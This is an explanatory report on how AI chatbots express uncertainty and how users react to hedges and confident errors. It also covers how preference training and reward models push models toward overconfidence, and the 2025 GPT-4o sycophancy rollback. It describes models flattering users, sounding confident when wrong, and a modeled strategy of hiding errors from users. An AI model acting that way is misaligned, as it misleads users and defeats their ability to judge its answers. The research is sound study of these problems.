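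Accurate hedges reduced acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 points. The researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged placements fell from 59% to 34%. Participants then made decisions about as good as those of people who could see the board. No product could hedge this accurately, since that would require knowing which of its answers were wrong.

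The team also tried a method that a real product could use. GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that had played the Worker, estimated how likely each available piece was to be the intended one. When its estimates were spread widely across the pieces, the message included a hedge. The method produced 42 hedges, 29 of them on wrong placements, for a precision of 69%.

Participants accepted 41% of the wrong placements that had these hedges, down from 57% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the 13 right placements with hedges, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. The team reports no significance test for this second drop, and 13 placements are too few to estimate its size precisely. Still, it suggests that hedging a right answer can make people doubt it when they would otherwise have accepted it.

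The hedges' precision of 69% was only about five points higher than random hedging would have achieved, since 64% of all the placements were wrong. GPT-4.1's reported confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong placements in the study. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to hedges that carry almost no information, and more informative hedges could well do better.

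### How precise hedges need to be

The threshold rule can also show when imprecise hedges are worth having. As before, acting on a right answer gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses L points. The precision, q, is the share of hedged answers that are wrong. Suppose a hedge lowers the probability that users accept an answer by w if the answer is wrong and by r if it is right.

1. Each hedged answer that is wrong saves the user L × w points on average.
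2. Each hedged answer that is right costs the user r points on average.
3. Hedging therefore helps when qLw > (1 − q)r, which rearranges to

q > r/(r + Lw).

If users react equally to both kinds of hedge, r and w cancel and the required precision is 1/(1 + L), which is 50% when L is 1 and 25% when L is 3. So a model should hedge groups of answers whose chance of being right is below L/(1 + L), the same threshold as for abstaining.

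In the puzzle experiment, hedging reduced users' acceptance of right placements by 38 points, but of wrong ones by only 16. If accepting a wrong placement is as harmful as rejecting a right one (L = 1), the share of hedges that must fall on wrong placements for hedging to help rises to 70%, just above the 69% that the model achieved. If it is three times as harmful (L = 3), the required share is 44%, so the same hedges would help.

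Participants may have reacted more strongly to misplaced hedges because these cast doubt on right placements that an accurate description had made convincing. They had already rejected many of the wrong placements after reading the description, so a hedge there could change fewer judgments.

The results for the whole experiment give a similar picture. Out of 100 placements, 36 right and 64 wrong, the acceptance rates imply the following changes compared with giving the description alone:

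| Hedges | Fewer wrong placements accepted | Fewer right placements accepted | Penalty (L) above which hedging helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on wrong placements | 13 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Chosen by the AI's own uncertainty | 4 | 7 | 1.5 |

The differences behind the second row were not statistically significant, so the 1.5 is only a rough guide. The calculation also counts a correct placement as a complete loss whenever a participant didn't accept it. Some participants would have asked the Worker to explain and then accepted the placement, losing only the effort of asking. If checking is quick, even imprecise hedges become more attractive.

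Poorly targeted hedging can therefore be worse than no hedging when errors do little harm, but better when they do serious harm. This weakens the general case for adding more warnings. It also gives a developer a legitimate reason to leave out hedges that its model can't target at likely errors, even if it has no wish to seem impressive.

### Why the model hedged the wrong placements

Poelitz and colleagues found that the uncertainty of GPT-4.1 and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, reflected some sources of error but not others. When the instructions became vaguer, the models made more mistakes and also reported more uncertainty. When the researchers instead added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% but the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models often chose a wrong piece with nearly as much confidence, rather than dividing their confidence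 among the similar pieces.

Users need a warning most in this second case, because the Worker's mistake looks reasonable. A rule that added a hedge whenever a model's uncertainty was above that model's median would have hedged 57–68% of the wrong placements, but also 41–48% of the right ones. The models seldom expressed doubt unprompted. When the puzzle was shown as an image, they asked for clarification on 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of the instructions.

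Models can do better on factual questions. Tao and colleagues measured how well the wording of an answer separates right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini scored 0.76 with an ordinary prompt and 0.81 when the prompt also asked it to hedge if unsure. On PopQA, the same instruction raised its score from 0.57 to 0.67.

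These scores count "I don't know" as zero confidence, so some of GPT-5-mini's success on SimpleQA comes from abstaining rather than hedging well. Other models did much worse. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored 0.47 on SimpleQA with the ordinary prompt and 0.56 with the instruction to hedge. Whether users should pay attention to a hedge depends on the model and the kind of question, and most users have no way to find out how reliable a model's hedges are on a given kind of question.

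### Differences between users, and between high and low stakes

Some people check an AI's answers even when it expresses no uncertainty. In an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, Yazan and colleagues found that some participants always verified its answers and others never did, although all had access to fact-checking tools. Whether they verified answers depended mainly on their own characteristics.

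People who check every answer benefit mainly from answers without a hedge, because those could be the ones they can safely skip checking. This works only if the model seldom leaves an error unhedged. People who never check can benefit only if a hedge leads them to discard the answer or start checking. In the puzzle experiment, participants accepted a third of the wrong placements that carried a hedge, even though the hedges were perfectly accurate.

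Users who check an AI's answer also need a good way to do so. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but this may be because more careful people were more likely to consult them. Expertise should matter for the same reason. A doctor who reads "I'm not sure" about a drug dose can often settle the question, while a patient may only become more anxious.

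There is less evidence on the effect of stakes. The experiments cover medical questions, geography, moral judgments and puzzles, but these tasks differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate that effect. None of the experiments on hedging described here varied the penalty for error while keeping the questions the same. Under the threshold rule, people should give more weight to doubt as the penalty rises, but these experiments don't show whether they do. Participants who lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer may also be more careless than they would be with their own health or money.

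A general warning may be enough to make readers more careful. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people read genuine passages and passages with minor or major hallucinations. Some first saw a warning that AI-generated text can contain hallucinations. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of both kinds of hallucination but had no significant effect on that of genuine text. Unlike GPT-4.1's hedges, it made people more discerning, even though it didn't identify any particular passage as doubtful. It may have prompted them to look for errors they could recognize.

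The participants' behavior changed less than their beliefs. Those who saw the warning disliked more of the passages, but the warning had little effect on how often they liked or shared them. A product team that measured only sharing could conclude that the warning had no effect.

### Lower trust and lost customers

These experiments are less relevant to Xing's forecast than they may seem, because the forecast is about people abandoning a product. A person can doubt one answer and still like the assistant that gave it, and may even like it more for the warning.

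For *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance. This conflicts with the idea that users always prefer the most confident assistant. But some doubt seems natural in a game where every clue has several plausible answers, and people may want more certainty when they ask for the date of an event or the dose of a drug.

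Nahar and colleagues, by contrast, found that people preferred hallucinations to refusals. Users may mind getting no answer more than getting one with a warning, which would explain both results. If so, Xing's argument is stronger against abstaining than against hedging. But the two experiments used different tasks, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. A direct test would give people the same doubtful answers in three forms (plain, hedged and withheld) and ask how satisfied they were with each.

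There is very little evidence on how stated uncertainty affects what users will pay. Kirk and colleagues collected hypothetical bids, but these reveal little about factual questions, and the bidding experiment with real money tested the effects of AI errors rather than stated uncertainty.

Evidence about repeat use is scarcer still. The experiments with hedges took place in single sessions, mostly with paid participants. Participants couldn't switch to a more confident AI if the hedges annoyed them, and they had no reason to return if they found the hedges useful. A company could fill this gap fairly easily by giving some users a version that hedges and comparing how many in each group still use or pay for the product several months later.

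## Whether users turn against confident advisers once errors come to light

In most experiments on hedging, participants never learned which of the AI's answers were wrong, but real users sometimes find out. Someone who follows a chatbot's directions to a shop that closed last year discovers the error on arrival, and may blame the chatbot more if it gave no warning that it could be wrong. A chatbot that attracts users with a confident tone could therefore lose some of them once they discover its errors.

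Psychologists have studied this possibility with human advisers for more than twenty years. In their experiments, errors count against confident advisers once people discover them, but the effect depends heavily on how easy the errors are to discover.

### Confident witnesses and forecasters

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Confidence also affected how knowledgeable the advisers seemed. Price and Stone used the term "confidence heuristic" for the shortcut of assuming that more confident advice is better.

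*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested what happens when a confident source makes a mistake. The British Psychological Society describes one experiment in which people judged two witnesses to a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

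MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explained this reversal in a 2008 paper. When people know nothing else about a source, they assume that its confidence is a sign of accuracy. Once they can compare its confidence with its accuracy, they judge the source by how well the two match. On this account, a chatbot that states one false date with certainty leads users to doubt all its other confident answers, while one that hedged the date loses less credibility.

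### What happens when feedback is free, absent or costly

The findings on stock advisers and witnesses seem to conflict. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference lay in how easily people could check a source's record. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants made a first estimate, received advice from a fictional adviser, and could then revise their answer. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30% sure. For the first five photographs, an adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants saw the true weight each time.

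Among advisers who had been right, the confident ones received an average credibility rating of 4.00, compared with 3.67 for the unconfident ones. Among those who had been wrong, the confident advisers were rated lower, at 2.23 compared with 2.84. Confidence therefore raised credibility by 0.33 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 0.61 when it was wrong.

If ratings change in proportion to the share of wrong advice, confidence helps an adviser until about 35% of the advice is wrong (0.33 ÷ 0.94). In a second study with the same kind of feedback, the figure is about 19%. These are rough interpolations, since no adviser had a mixed record, but they suggest that confident advisers can make a fair number of visible errors and still benefit from their confidence.

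The researchers also measured reliance as how far participants moved from their own estimate toward the adviser's. They moved 84% of the way toward advisers with a good record and 54% toward those with a bad one. The adviser's confidence had no significant effect on reliance. Participants thought less of an adviser who was confidently wrong, but they gave that adviser's estimates about as much weight as those of an unconfident adviser who was equally wrong.

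In the second study, 377 people did the same task with five photographs. Some received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some could buy it, and some received none. The table shows how far they moved toward the advice.

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | No |
| None | 93% | 60% | Yes |
| For sale | 77% | 54% | Yes |

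Without feedback, people followed accurate and inaccurate advisers equally, and confidence gave an adviser a large advantage. Free feedback removed most of that advantage but didn't turn it into a disadvantage.

The group that could buy feedback most resembles chatbot users, because checking an answer usually takes some effort. Feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, and a participant could win at most two tickets per photograph. Participants bought feedback only 22% of the time. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of 5 when the adviser was unconfident and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. The adviser's accuracy did not affect how often they bought it.

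Confidence therefore made advisers more persuasive and made people less likely to find out whether the advice was wrong. People who didn't buy feedback moved 83% of the way toward the advice of confident advisers and 42% of the way toward that of unconfident ones. Among people who bought feedback, confidence had no effect on how far they followed the advice. People chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

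Even free, repeated feedback may not stop people from trusting advisers too much. In three studies in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), participants watched advisers predict how a stock would perform. Some advisers did better than chance, some no better, and some worse. Despite repeated feedback, participants overestimated the advisers' accuracy and bet on their predictions more than their records justified.

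### Doubt about the adviser and doubt about the outcome

People's reactions to uncertain advice depend on how the adviser expresses the uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favorably than confident ones. But they didn't dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was more likely than another.

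When participants chose between advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. But they disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added the word "probably". In later experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), advisers gave confidence intervals with their numerical estimates. In all but one study, participants were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval.

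These results suggest that some hedges hurt a company more than others. An expert could say "The team has a 70% chance of winning" with complete assurance because it describes the game, whereas "I'm not sure, but I think the team will win" describes a weakness in the adviser. OpenAI's preference for conversational phrases over percentages may therefore lead its models to use wording that makes an adviser look worse.

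The comparison with chatbots is limited, however. An adviser who gives a percentage for the result of a game shows good judgment, because nobody knows the score in advance. But a birthday is a settled fact, so a chatbot that answers "there's a 40% chance it's 15 June" still shows the user that it doesn't have the answer.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* also supports this distinction. It found that people who think more reflectively consider moderately confident forecasters more expert than highly confident ones, but not when the situation itself seems certain. It also found that advisers who make several predictions can appear more expert by varying their confidence across them, even if this lowers their average confidence. This is encouraging for the selective hedging that Yona and colleagues recommend, since a model that expresses confidence in some claims and doubt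 about others shows that it can tell them apart.

### When advisers compete for customers

Advisers who want customers have a reason to sound surer than they are. Van Zant (2021) points out that giving advice is a social act, so what advisers say can differ from what they privately believe. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) studied how competition affects advisers' overconfidence. Several advisers competed to sell their advice in one experiment, while each adviser had a single potential customer in another. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In a third experiment, competition had the same effect when some advisers were better than others.

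A 2009 *New Scientist* report on Moore's research, reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes an experiment in which volunteers earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, seeing how confident each adviser was but not the advice itself. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse one adviser's advice.

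In later rounds, feedback made buyers less likely to choose advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confident advisers had a larger effect.

One likely reason is that buyers can learn little about an adviser's skill in eight rounds. If one adviser is right 60% of the time and another 40%, there is a 46% chance that the worse adviser will have been right at least as often as the better one after three rounds. After eight rounds, the chance is still 28%. Buyers can see an adviser's confidence immediately, but they need many rounds to judge accuracy.

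Competition also makes it harder for honest advisers to attract customers. An honest adviser with one potential customer has to be more useful than the customer's own guess. In a market with four advisers, the honest one also has to beat three rivals, any of whom can attract buyers by exaggerating. AI companies compete in much the same way, which gives some support to Xing's argument that a chatbot would lose users if it admitted doubt more often than its rivals.

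Even in theory, checking facts may not be enough to get experts to admit ignorance. Backus and Little (2018) mathematically modeled experts who care about seeming competent. Admitting ignorance harms an expert's reputation because incompetent experts are more likely not to know an answer. In the model, the threat of being caught in an error never gets experts to say "I don't know". A guess might turn out to be right, so guessing can be the better choice, for much the same reason as under accuracy-only scoring.

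Backus and Little found that advisers have more reason to be honest about what they don't know when customers can learn how difficult the problem was. If a customer learns that nobody could have answered a question, "I don't know" no longer suggests incompetence. Chatbot users seldom have this information. Someone who asks for an obscure person's birthday and gets no answer can't tell whether the date is unavailable or a competing chatbot would have found it.

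### An AI's confidence before and after users learn the answer

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the same question with chatbots, involving 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer about how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. One wrong answer recommended starting labetalol at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

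Some screenshots had no reliability indicator. The others showed source icons, a high or low confidence rating (as a label, a percentage or a chat bubble), or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

Before they learned the truth, participants who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. In the same group, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The chatbot's stated confidence therefore had about the same small effect on ratings as whether the answer was true.

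After participants learned the correct answer, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression of the chatbot. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, average trust fell 1.42 points if the chatbot's answer was wrong and rose 0.45 points if it was right.

The comparison between types combined the high- and low-confidence versions of each, so it doesn't show whether a confident error reduced trust more than a hedged one. Warren and colleagues tested this separately. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. They conclude that people may judge a confidently presented error especially harshly.

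A larger fall doesn't necessarily leave a chatbot less trusted, because high-confidence indicators generally gave chatbots better initial ratings. The extra fall of about 0.15 points is close to the 0.15-point advantage in perceived accuracy that high confidence had given them. The two scales measure different things, but people may only have withdrawn the extra credit they gave at the start. If so, a seller who exaggerates confidence loses the benefit when users discover an error but ends up no worse off than one who hedged.

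Confidence had little effect on changes in trust compared with correctness. Of the variation in how trust changed that other factors didn't explain, correctness accounted for 46% and the confidence level for 0.4%.

The team also interviewed eight AI users, who reacted strongly to the idea of a confident error. A 17-year-old said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Others thought that low confidence would make a wrong answer less disappointing. Neither the interviews nor the large experiment shows whether customers leave, because the interviewees were predicting how they would react to imagined situations, and people in the experiment judged a single screenshot with nothing at stake.

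### Repeated conversations with an unreliable assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied reliance over several conversations. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" version always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" version for the wrong one. In the fifth, both versions disagreed with the student.

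The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, that conversation covered a question they had been very unsure about. In the third, it covered a question they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant argued for a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
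|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not significantly reduce students' reliance on the assistant. With feedback, students relied on it much less, although in the first experiment 61% still adopted its answer after it had been wrong four times out of four.

Students' trust started high and fell when they saw errors. A new chatbot may therefore not need to earn its users' trust, and a company gains little from early caution unless users later see errors.

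Feedback also had a drawback. In the third experiment, after feedback showed that the helpful assistant had been right four times, 67% of students let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of students who got no feedback. A good record makes a later confident error more persuasive, so users of a very accurate model may be especially vulnerable to its few mistakes.

Students didn't always act on their opinions of the assistant. In the second experiment, students with the unhelpful assistant rated it as wrong more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 among students with the helpful one), but they followed it just as often. A company that surveyed its users about trust could overestimate how much their doubts affect what they do.

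Jones and colleagues varied the assistant's accuracy but not its stated confidence. Every assistant argued for its answer, so the experiments don't show whether one that hedged its weaker answers would have kept more of its influence after errors came to light.

### A simple model of when confidence pays

Whether a seller benefits from a confident tone depends on how much it gains from that tone and how much it loses when users discover errors. The following illustrative model uses invented numbers.

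Suppose a chatbot is unsure of an answer. If it presents the answer confidently instead of hedging, its seller gains b, through a better rating or a user who stays longer. A share e of these answers are wrong, and users detect a share d of the errors. The seller loses k more from each detected error than it would have if the chatbot had hedged.

1. The chance that a given answer is wrong and that the user finds out is e × d.
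2. The expected cost of sounding confident is therefore e × d × k.
3. Confidence pays when b > e × d × k, which means when d < b/(e × k).

With b = 1, e = 0.3 and k = 10, the break-even detection rate is 1/(0.3 × 10), or one third. The seller does better by sounding confident if users notice fewer than a third of the errors, and by hedging if they notice more.

Detecting errors matters only if users respond strongly enough. With k = 3, the seller's expected loss from errors is at most 0.9, even if users notice every one, so confidence is always more profitable. Refunds, legal sanctions and contracts that customers can easily cancel would all raise k.

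If users notice half of the errors, a confident tone loses the seller 0.5 per answer (1 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = −0.5). The seller could start hedging, or could make confidence profitable in either of two ways.

| | Seller's gain per uncertain answer | Wrong answers per 100 | Wrong answers nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Half as many errors | +0.25 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Errors half as noticeable | +0.25 | 30 | 22.5 |

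A seller benefits exactly as much from making errors half as noticeable as from making half as many. Making fewer errors reduces users' false beliefs, but making errors less noticeable increases them, leaving users with three times as many as if the seller had halved the errors instead.

Hiding a chatbot's errors can be easier than reducing them, which usually requires a better model. The chatbot can leave out its sources, give long and fluent explanations, or make claims too vague to contradict. A company may encourage this unintentionally if it tests two versions and keeps the one that produces fewer complaints, because that version's errors may just be harder to see.

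Confidence itself can also lower the detection rate. In the study by Sah and colleagues, participants bought feedback on about 32% of an unconfident adviser's estimates and 13% of a confident adviser's. If users check a chatbot's answers at those rates and find every error they check for, the model's expected cost of confidence (with e = 0.3 and k = 10) is about 0.95 at the higher rate and 0.38 at the lower one. A seller who assumed users would check confident answers as often as hedged ones would think confidence barely broke even, when it was clearly profitable.

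One person Warren and colleagues interviewed described this effect. She took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." People in the experiment by Park and colleagues reported fewer errors in confidently worded reasoning, which also fits this pattern.

### Which errors users can find

Users are much more likely to detect errors on some questions than on others. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to recognize, and that feedback from the outside world is often late, unclear or absent. The table shows how this applies to several kinds of question.

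| Question | How an error comes to light | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop opening hours | The user finds the shop closed | Very little |
| Code | The program fails | The fault may appear only with unusual inputs |
| An obscure date or citation | The user looks it up | The user has to suspect it first |
| Diet, investment or career advice | The results disappoint, perhaps years later | Many other things could have caused the result |
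| History, politics or personal conflicts | Often it never does | Nothing settles the question decisively |

A seller who follows the model would hedge where users can find errors and sound confident elsewhere. With the same invented numbers, if users notice 90% of the errors in code, the expected loss from sounding confident is 2.7, well above the gain of 1. If they notice 5% of the errors in career advice, the expected loss is only 0.15. Users need the opposite, because a warning helps most when they have no other way to tell that an answer is doubtful.

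Frequent users are more likely to learn that a chatbot makes mistakes, though this doesn't tell them which of its other answers are wrong. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's uncertain answers are wrong and users notice only 10% of errors, so each uncertain answer has a 3% chance of containing an error that the user notices. The chance that a user has noticed at least one error is about 26% after 10 such answers and about 78% after 50.

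A survey by Warren and colleagues suggests that most chatbot users have already noticed errors. Of 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least monthly, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. They were still using chatbots, so these errors hadn't driven them away. But the survey excluded people who used chatbots less than once a month, including any who had given up on them because of errors.

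About 95% of the respondents said they verified answers at least sometimes, but only 14 said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online, while comparing answers from several chatbots was among the least common. Most users therefore have little chance to find out that a competing product is more reliable or expresses uncertainty more accurately.

Businesses can do better by testing a chatbot on questions whose answers they already know. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis also run such tests and publish the error rates, which can warn customers about mistakes they would not have noticed. But Artificial Analysis's benchmark, AA-Omniscience, uses questions with a single short answer, which a user could often look up. Its results are little help in judging advice on diets, careers and personal conflicts, where confident errors are most likely to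 go unnoticed.

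## How user ratings enter training, and what it costs to correct for them

Developers ask people to compare a chatbot's answers during training, and some also collect reactions from users. These raters can miss errors for the same reasons users do. If they mark an answer down because it sounds unsure, training can spread that preference to everything the model writes.

### From a vote to a model's wording

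The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give preferred answers higher scores.
3. Further training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, set out the usual formula for the second step, which treats the scores as a forecast of the vote. If two answers score A and B, the predicted share of raters who prefer the first is

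1/(1 + e^(B − A)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 0.2 points predicts that 55% of raters will choose the first answer.

A hypothetical example shows how a small preference can grow. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and hedges half of its answers at random. Raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, and 55% choose the unhedged one.

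1. The reward model learns to score plain wording ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher.
2. Training raises the chatbot's average score, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has weight β, the best result multiplies the odds of plain wording by e^(0.2/β).
3. With β at 0.1, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 7.4:1. The model now gives 88 plain answers and 12 hedged ones.
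4. The facts in the answers haven't changed, so 60 of them are still right.

If readers take a plain answer to mean 90% confidence and a hedged one to mean 50%, the average confidence they perceive rises from 70% to 85%, while accuracy stays at 60%.

Raters preferred the plain answer to the hedged one by 55% to 45%, but the model now gives the plain answer 88% of the time. The reward model adds the same 0.2 points to every plain answer, so the model gains by choosing plain wording nearly every time. With β at 0.05, the model would hedge in about 2 answers out of 100.

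The example assumes that raters can't tell which answers are wrong. If they checked the facts, they could prefer hedges on wrong answers and unhedged wording on right ones, and a reward model could learn that distinction instead.

### Evidence from GPT-3, GPT-4 and early reward models

The pretrained version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had internal confidence in its multiple-choice answers that closely matched its accuracy. Post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, made the match much worse. Because post-training includes more than ratings, this comparison doesn't show whether ratings were the cause.

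*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar change in wording across three versions of GPT-3. The base model and the version trained on example answers hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", but the version trained with RLHF did the reverse.

The same paper looked for the cause in four public collections of human comparisons. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore preferred plain statements, with a mild bias against hedges and no liking for emphasis.

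A reward model trained on these comparisons had a much stronger bias. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula above, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged statements implies that 99.7% of raters would choose the plain version. In the human comparisons, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The scores cover only the openings of replies, such as "I think it's", and a reward model may behave oddly on fragments, but they still suggest that a reward model can greatly amplify its raters' preferences.

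Leng and colleagues made two copies of each answer and added a confidence score of 0 to 3 to one and 7 to 10 to the other. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even for answers that raters had originally rejected.

They then trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, using a reward model with this bias, and asked for a confidence score in some of the training questions. When the model reasoned before answering, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, barely changed, from 71.0% to 71.9%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.27 as the model became more overconfident, like the one in the invented example.

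The results were less damaging when the training questions didn't ask the model to state its confidence. Llama 3's calibration error fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons that Leng and colleagues report, probably because RLHF also raised the model's accuracy closer to its high stated confidence. Training on ratings can therefore make a model sound more confident while narrowing the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

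### Tests on newer models

Reward models have improved since 2024, but they are still biased against hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top one in a prominent ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and stated others plainly.

A good reward model should score an answer lower for hedging if the answer is right, and higher if it is wrong. All five reward models instead preferred wrong answers without hedging to wrong answers with it. Hedging only the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. In cases where a model picks the wrong answer for this reason, training would teach a chatbot to prefer confident wrong answers to hedged right ones.

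*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On a test of general knowledge, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.08 for the largest Llama model but from 0.06 to 0.38 for the smallest Gemma model, so post-training doesn't always cause a large loss of calibration.

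These figures cover all of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to isolating the ratings by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and the version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

Preference data can also push a model toward hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), one reward model learned from pairs in which the preferred response contained more hedges. The correlation between its preferences and the number of hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred responses were also longer and used more exclamation marks, so hedging may not explain the whole change. Still, a reward model does not seem to have a fixed bias against expressed uncertainty, and different ratings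 could produce different behavior.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) cites the update as an example of personality training going wrong, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too much.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, described two ways users' reactions had influenced the release. First, the update added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Second, a small share of users tried the new version in a live comparison before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off,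 but OpenAI released it anyway.

The episode shows that ratings from ordinary users can reach a widely used product and make it worse. It isn't direct evidence about confidence, because flattery differs from confidence. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a flattering model agrees, while a confident one may firmly correct the user. A model that lacks confidence may even flatter more readily, by giving up a right answer when challenged.

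Fein and colleagues could reduce a reward model's bias against hedging by removing one simple pattern from its internal calculations. But the same technique couldn't reduce agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement when users were right or causing other problems. Even on questions they could otherwise judge correctly, the five reward models sided with a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

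### Confidence and doubt on public voting sites

On Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena, anyone can ask a question and get answers from two unnamed models. Users can then pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers, according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). They learn the models' names only after voting, so a brand's reputation can't easily influence the vote, but they can vote without checking either answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which studies about 137,000 votes from a similar site backed by the French government, points out that rankings based on such votes measure preference rather than accuracy.

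Findeis and colleagues analyzed 10,000 English conversations from Arena from June to August 2024. An AI judge decided which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, and they compared its decisions with users' votes. A score of 1 means the response with more of the trait always won, −1 means it always lost, and 0 means the trait had no relation to the votes.

| Trait | Association with votes |
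|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Longer | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More evasive tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

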